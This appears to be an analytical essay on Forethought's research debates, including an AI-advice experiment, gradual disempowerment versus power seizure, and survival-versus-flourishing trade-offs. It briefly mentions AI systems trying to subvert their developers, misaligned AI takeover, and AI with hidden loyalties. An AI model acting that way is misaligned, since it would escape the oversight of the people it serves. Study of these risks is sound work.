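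Most of these tools could also help the wrong people. Private negotiation systems would be useful to companies that wanted to fix prices, or to a small group plotting a coup. A program that finds loopholes in a constitution would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. The coordination sketches acknowledge these risks and add that wealthy users might get the benefits first. They argue that somebody will build such tools anyway, so careful people should start early and choose the safer versions. People can make this argument about almost any dangerous technology, and here it depends on builders knowing which versions are safer. The sketches acknowledge that nobody can yet be confident about that.

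Tools for judging information have their own dangers. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes how governments or companies could use AI to spread personalised propaganda, or to monitor what people say and punish them for it. It also describes how, even without bad intentions, an early, imperfect system could win the public's trust and then be very hard to replace with a better one, which would lock in the early system's mistakes.

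### Advice for an executive dividing computing power

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) tests what good AI advice might look like in practice. One researcher wrote the research note, and Forethought posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum from its shared account. In one of its four scenarios, a senior executive at OpenAI is about to meet the heads of the evaluation, capabilities, product and alignment teams, who will each ask for more computing power for the next three months. In this scenario, AI does most of the company's intellectual work, so dividing the computing power amounts to deciding how many researchers each team has.

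The researcher wanted the AI to point this out before recommending anything. It should ask whether a lobbying contest in a meeting was a sensible way to decide, suggest a better process and present the strongest case for each team. If the executive said there was no time, it should give an answer. In the researcher's model reply, the AI leaned towards a meaningful increase for alignment and disclosed that this was partly because of the benefits to society. In the last exchange, the executive dismissed the alignment team's concerns as science fiction and asked how to justify giving the team very little. In the model reply, the AI disagreed briefly, then helped with an honest explanation.

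The researcher tried the prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their answers were too opinionated and too absorbed in the details of the attached plans, and they didn't ask about constraints or question the process. This is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because the researcher spent a couple of days on the exercise, both wrote the ideal answers and judged the models against them, and called the conclusions very tentative. Newer models may also behave differently. The model reply also shows how hard it is to give neutral advice, since someone on the capabilities team might reasonably ask why the company's own AI was arguing for a rival's budget.

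### When the safeguards themselves become permanent

All of this involves making rules before anyone understands the technology well. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has warned that adopting the wrong rules too early could freeze society into a poor political and economic order, which is the outcome regulators feared. Ball takes advanced AI seriously, so the disagreement is about timing and government power. Hanson made a related objection to MacAskill's earlier work, saying that MacAskill wanted a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Anyone who wanted to halt change permanently would have an obvious reason to seize such a power.

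MacAskill proposes giving major new laws and institutions an expiry date, after which they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A great deal could happen in 20 years of very fast progress, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after AI systems have performed a set amount of computation.

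Expiry dates help with rules that turn out to be mistaken, but they help much less against a government that is entrenching itself, because that government would control the renewal. The leaders MacAskill describes get from ten years to twenty and then forty by repeatedly extending a temporary emergency power. Renewal should need the consent of people who don't benefit from the rule, such as opposition parties or other countries.

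Ball's warning applies most strongly to rules that reduce the number of people able to object later. One example is a licensing system that would leave only one approved AI developer, since it would weaken the competitors and critics who might have got it repealed. The warning applies less to a requirement that the army buy AI from several suppliers, which a later legislature could drop if it proved wasteful. Waiting also has drawbacks, because customs can become difficult to change even without legislation. For example, companies that have spent years owning AI systems outright will resist any later change.

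## Where Dalton, his colleagues and their critics differ

Most of what Dalton has written in his own name about Forethought's thinking is in his replies to Lizka's recruitment post. Lizka enjoyed working at Forethought but thought the team's worldviews were too similar and that staff could have been better at joint projects and at giving each other feedback. Lizka also thought they too often looked for problems they could solve instead of trying to understand what was going to happen.

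Lizka was more specific in a later comment (listed under *All of Lizka's Comments + Replies*), writing that most of Forethought's work seemed to rest on ideas taken at least partly from a narrow group of thinkers, roughly Joe Carlsmith, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote a well-known report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to subvert their developers. Lizka worried that people who borrow a model of the world may not notice that they reject one of its assumptions. Lizka also thought colleagues tended to judge outcomes by how much welfare they contained, and thought less in terms of rights, virtues or relationships.

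### How Dalton answered

Dalton disputed only part of this. He thought that collaboration went pretty well on average, since staff had co-authored most of Forethought's pieces, and that they already gave each other plenty of feedback. He endorsed Lizka's other criticisms, apparently including the one about solvable problems. Agreeing with that one fits a little awkwardly with his view that research should lead to action, because practical effects are hardest to show for work that aims only at understanding. One colleague in the thread worried that too much emphasis on impact could kill curiosity, but added that others at Forethought wanted more emphasis on it.

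He agreed that most of the staff, though not Lizka, held views somewhat similar to those of Carlsmith, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, "but I think that's mostly not via deferral?" He wanted people who could explore other perspectives, such as gradual disempowerment, AI personas (the characters that language models adopt) and coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of parts with different aims. He also agreed that Forethought had a somewhat consequentialist default, a habit of judging actions by their results, though he thought "often we don't actually endorse this on reflection".

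Deference matters because six people who reach a conclusion separately provide better evidence for it than one person and five followers. But hiring can produce agreement without any deference. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, written by someone who now works at Forethought, says that every Forethought report they had read won them over. If an organisation attracts people like this, they will tend to agree with each other, however independently they think. Dalton hoped that the hiring round would bring in more perspectives, but he didn't say how different they could be. His colleagues disagreed about this. One expected that hiring people with completely different assumptions about AI would be frustrating, while another had a shortlist that included somebody who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion.

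### Gradual disempowerment or a seizure of power

Forethought's research on coups is about people who deliberately take power. In their 2025 paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without anyone trying to take power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. If AI becomes better and cheaper at almost everything, including making decisions and keeping people company, each organisation has a reason to replace its people.

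Workers who lose their wages also lose the bargaining power they had from being able to strike. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to look after its citizens. AI systems also produce most of what people read and watch, which removes an old limit on culture. In the past, a group whose ideas stopped it from working would have lost out to other groups. Each of these losses makes the others harder to resist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, adds that people will probably compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous systems.

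Davidson was not convinced, and explained why in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. People without wages could still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages. AI might produce most culture, but humans would still have the money and so decide what sold.

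Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence, but he can't see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if they had truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guesses that everybody losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real control. For example, the British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how it is spent. He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up rubber-stamping its decisions, and if it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson wondered why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the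 AI's goals. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. That seems right, but Kulveit's question about whom the AI would serve doesn't depend on how the kings lost power.

A more damaging reply came from another of the paper's authors, who expects that making AI safe will greatly reduce its performance. If so, companies and armies could feel forced to use misaligned AI even after somebody had worked out how to align it. Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI, but he would call this a misalignment problem. That part of the dispute is about labels, but the two sides also disagree about what would happen if every system did what its owner wanted. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) supports Kulveit here,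 on the grounds that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective.

### What each view implies for institutions

Someone who mainly fears coups will want the safeguards in the coup report, such as audits for hidden loyalties. These would do little for people who had become unnecessary, who would need an income and political influence that didn't depend on their work. Davidson sketches a scheme in which the state taxes AI and gives everyone some of the money, but requires them to invest it and spend only the yearly returns. People would then have an income without the state having to redistribute money every year. Kulveit's worry would still apply, because the state would have to keep protecting their property, and people who lost it might not be able to go back to work, as they usually can today.

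Some measures reduce one danger but worsen the other. Splitting AI development among many companies and countries makes a coup harder, but it also creates more competitors, each under pressure to hand decisions to AI. When Davidson tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. The blocs couldn't make reliable agreements because none would let a rival's AI inspect its training data and code. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. Nora Ammann's *gradual paths to collective flourishing* starts from two failures: domination by a single actor and erosion through competition. Treating them together seems sensible, since a policy aimed at only one could easily make the other more likely.

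They also disagree about timing. Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand the problem better once it begins, whereas a coup might be over before anyone could respond. This is a good argument only if people can still change course once disempowerment has begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a useful test, which is whether people can preserve or restore meaningful agency as they come to depend on AI.

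Several observations would favour Kulveit's view:

- governments and companies find that they can't stop using AI systems they have relied on for years
- safer models keep losing customers to less safe ones
- states neglect their citizens as tax revenue shifts from wages to automated firms

Davidson's view would be stronger if aligning AI systems barely reduced their performance, and if rival powers used aligned systems to make agreements that lasted. A seizure of power would be the more urgent worry if there were evidence that systems had hidden loyalties, or that leaders were keeping the most capable systems for themselves.

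There is little direct evidence yet. *Who's in Charge?* examines how individuals use AI, and distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural process that Kulveit describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, and notes that they all assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped before AI could replace most workers, much of the pressure to replace them would stop too.

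Nothing public shows whether Dalton agrees with Davidson. He has said only that he wants people at Forethought who can explore gradual disempowerment, which he could want even if he thought it unlikely. The launch statement doesn't rank the challenges it lists, so it doesn't settle the matter either. MacAskill has said the staff disagree about both AI takeover and gradual disempowerment, and Forethought interviewed Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, on its podcast.

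### Survival and flourishing

The other dispute is about how much effort should go into making the future better, beyond making sure that there is one. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that the two are of roughly similar priority. He and Philip Trammell give the formal version in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025):

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do. An F of 1 means a "best feasible" future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. "Survival" here means avoiding anything that nearly guarantees a future of almost no value. A permanent AI takeover could therefore count as a failure to survive even if some people stayed alive.

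MacAskill's illustrative numbers, which he says are close to his own views, are 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F. The future is then worth 0.08. Making survival certain raises this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future perfect if we survive raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Perfect flourishing offers the larger gain when S is greater than F, and perfect survival does when F is greater. The first two rows below use figures from MacAskill and Trammell, and the others show how someone with different views could get a different answer.

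| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

The last row roughly matches the view of someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone. For them, survival should come first even if they agree with MacAskill about how far the future is likely to fall short.

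The disagreement in the third row is moral. Someone might think that a peaceful, prosperous and fair world would have most of the value any future could have. MacAskill thinks such a world might fall far short of the best feasible one. He and Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target, partly because a future's value may depend on several factors multiplied together. If there were four factors and society got each half right, it would achieve only about 6% of the possible value.

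MacAskill also says that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so he wants to aim for viatopia rather than a particular utopia. This is consistent with thinking that the best futures are a small target, since one can know that a target is small without knowing where it is. But it makes it very hard to tell whether any particular project has raised F. He does not claim that people should always maximise the good, and he accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. A person could therefore accept his arithmetic and still put survival first.

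### Can anyone improve the future on purpose?

The gains above assume that each problem is solved completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case fails, it is probably because of tractability. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems and rules for space usually need legislation, sometimes in many countries, and that legislation may go against the interests of the people voting for it. Many of these questions will also come up later, when far more AI labour will be available to work on them and early efforts may turn out to be irrelevant.

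They estimate that improving flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than improving survival, but that the problem is about 100 times larger and 10 to 100 times more neglected. Multiplying these ranges would make flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as important as survival at the margin. They claim only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", which seems appropriately cautious and suggests that they don't put much trust in the numbers.

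Part of their case that flourishing is neglected is that people already want to survive. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce by a tenth of a percentage point the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Nobody has a similar desire to see distant galaxies put to good use. But MacAskill and Trammell admit that this lack of desire may also make flourishing harder to work on, because it's easier to tell people about a danger to themselves than to make them care about something new.

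They also argue that a world which needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 0.19, a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 0.01, and each is equally likely. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they have saved therefore has an expected F of 0.019, compared with an average of 0.10 across the two worlds, so saving it is about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared. The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how strongly high risk is linked to bad government.

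Effects on flourishing are harder to predict than effects on survival. In their model, raising S always helps because they assume F is positive, but an attempt to raise F can lower it. For example, granting rights to AI systems could prevent enormous suffering or give political power to machines that feel nothing. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. That would cut MacAskill's factor of 36 to about seven, before allowing for tractability.

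MacAskill and Trammell's most persuasive reply is that work on AI takeover also seemed hopeless a decade ago. They were sceptical themselves, and dozens of organisations now do it. But the field took many years to grow, and a field can grow without reducing the risk it studies. They say work on flourishing looks comparatively better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away, so the evidence that moved Davidson towards shorter timelines in November 2026 weakens their case somewhat. MacAskill may disagree, since Forethought lists a January 2026 piece by him and Mia Taylor called *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

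Dalton's position is a little clearer here, but only because he signed the launch statement, endorsing its suggestion that reaching a near-best future might matter even more than avoiding existential catastrophe. His remark about consequentialism is the closest he has come to addressing the subject in his own name. The proposals in *Better Futures* on preventing autocracy and on deliberative AI are MacAskill's, not Dalton's. Dalton does not appear to have published his own estimates of S or F, or said how he would divide money between them.
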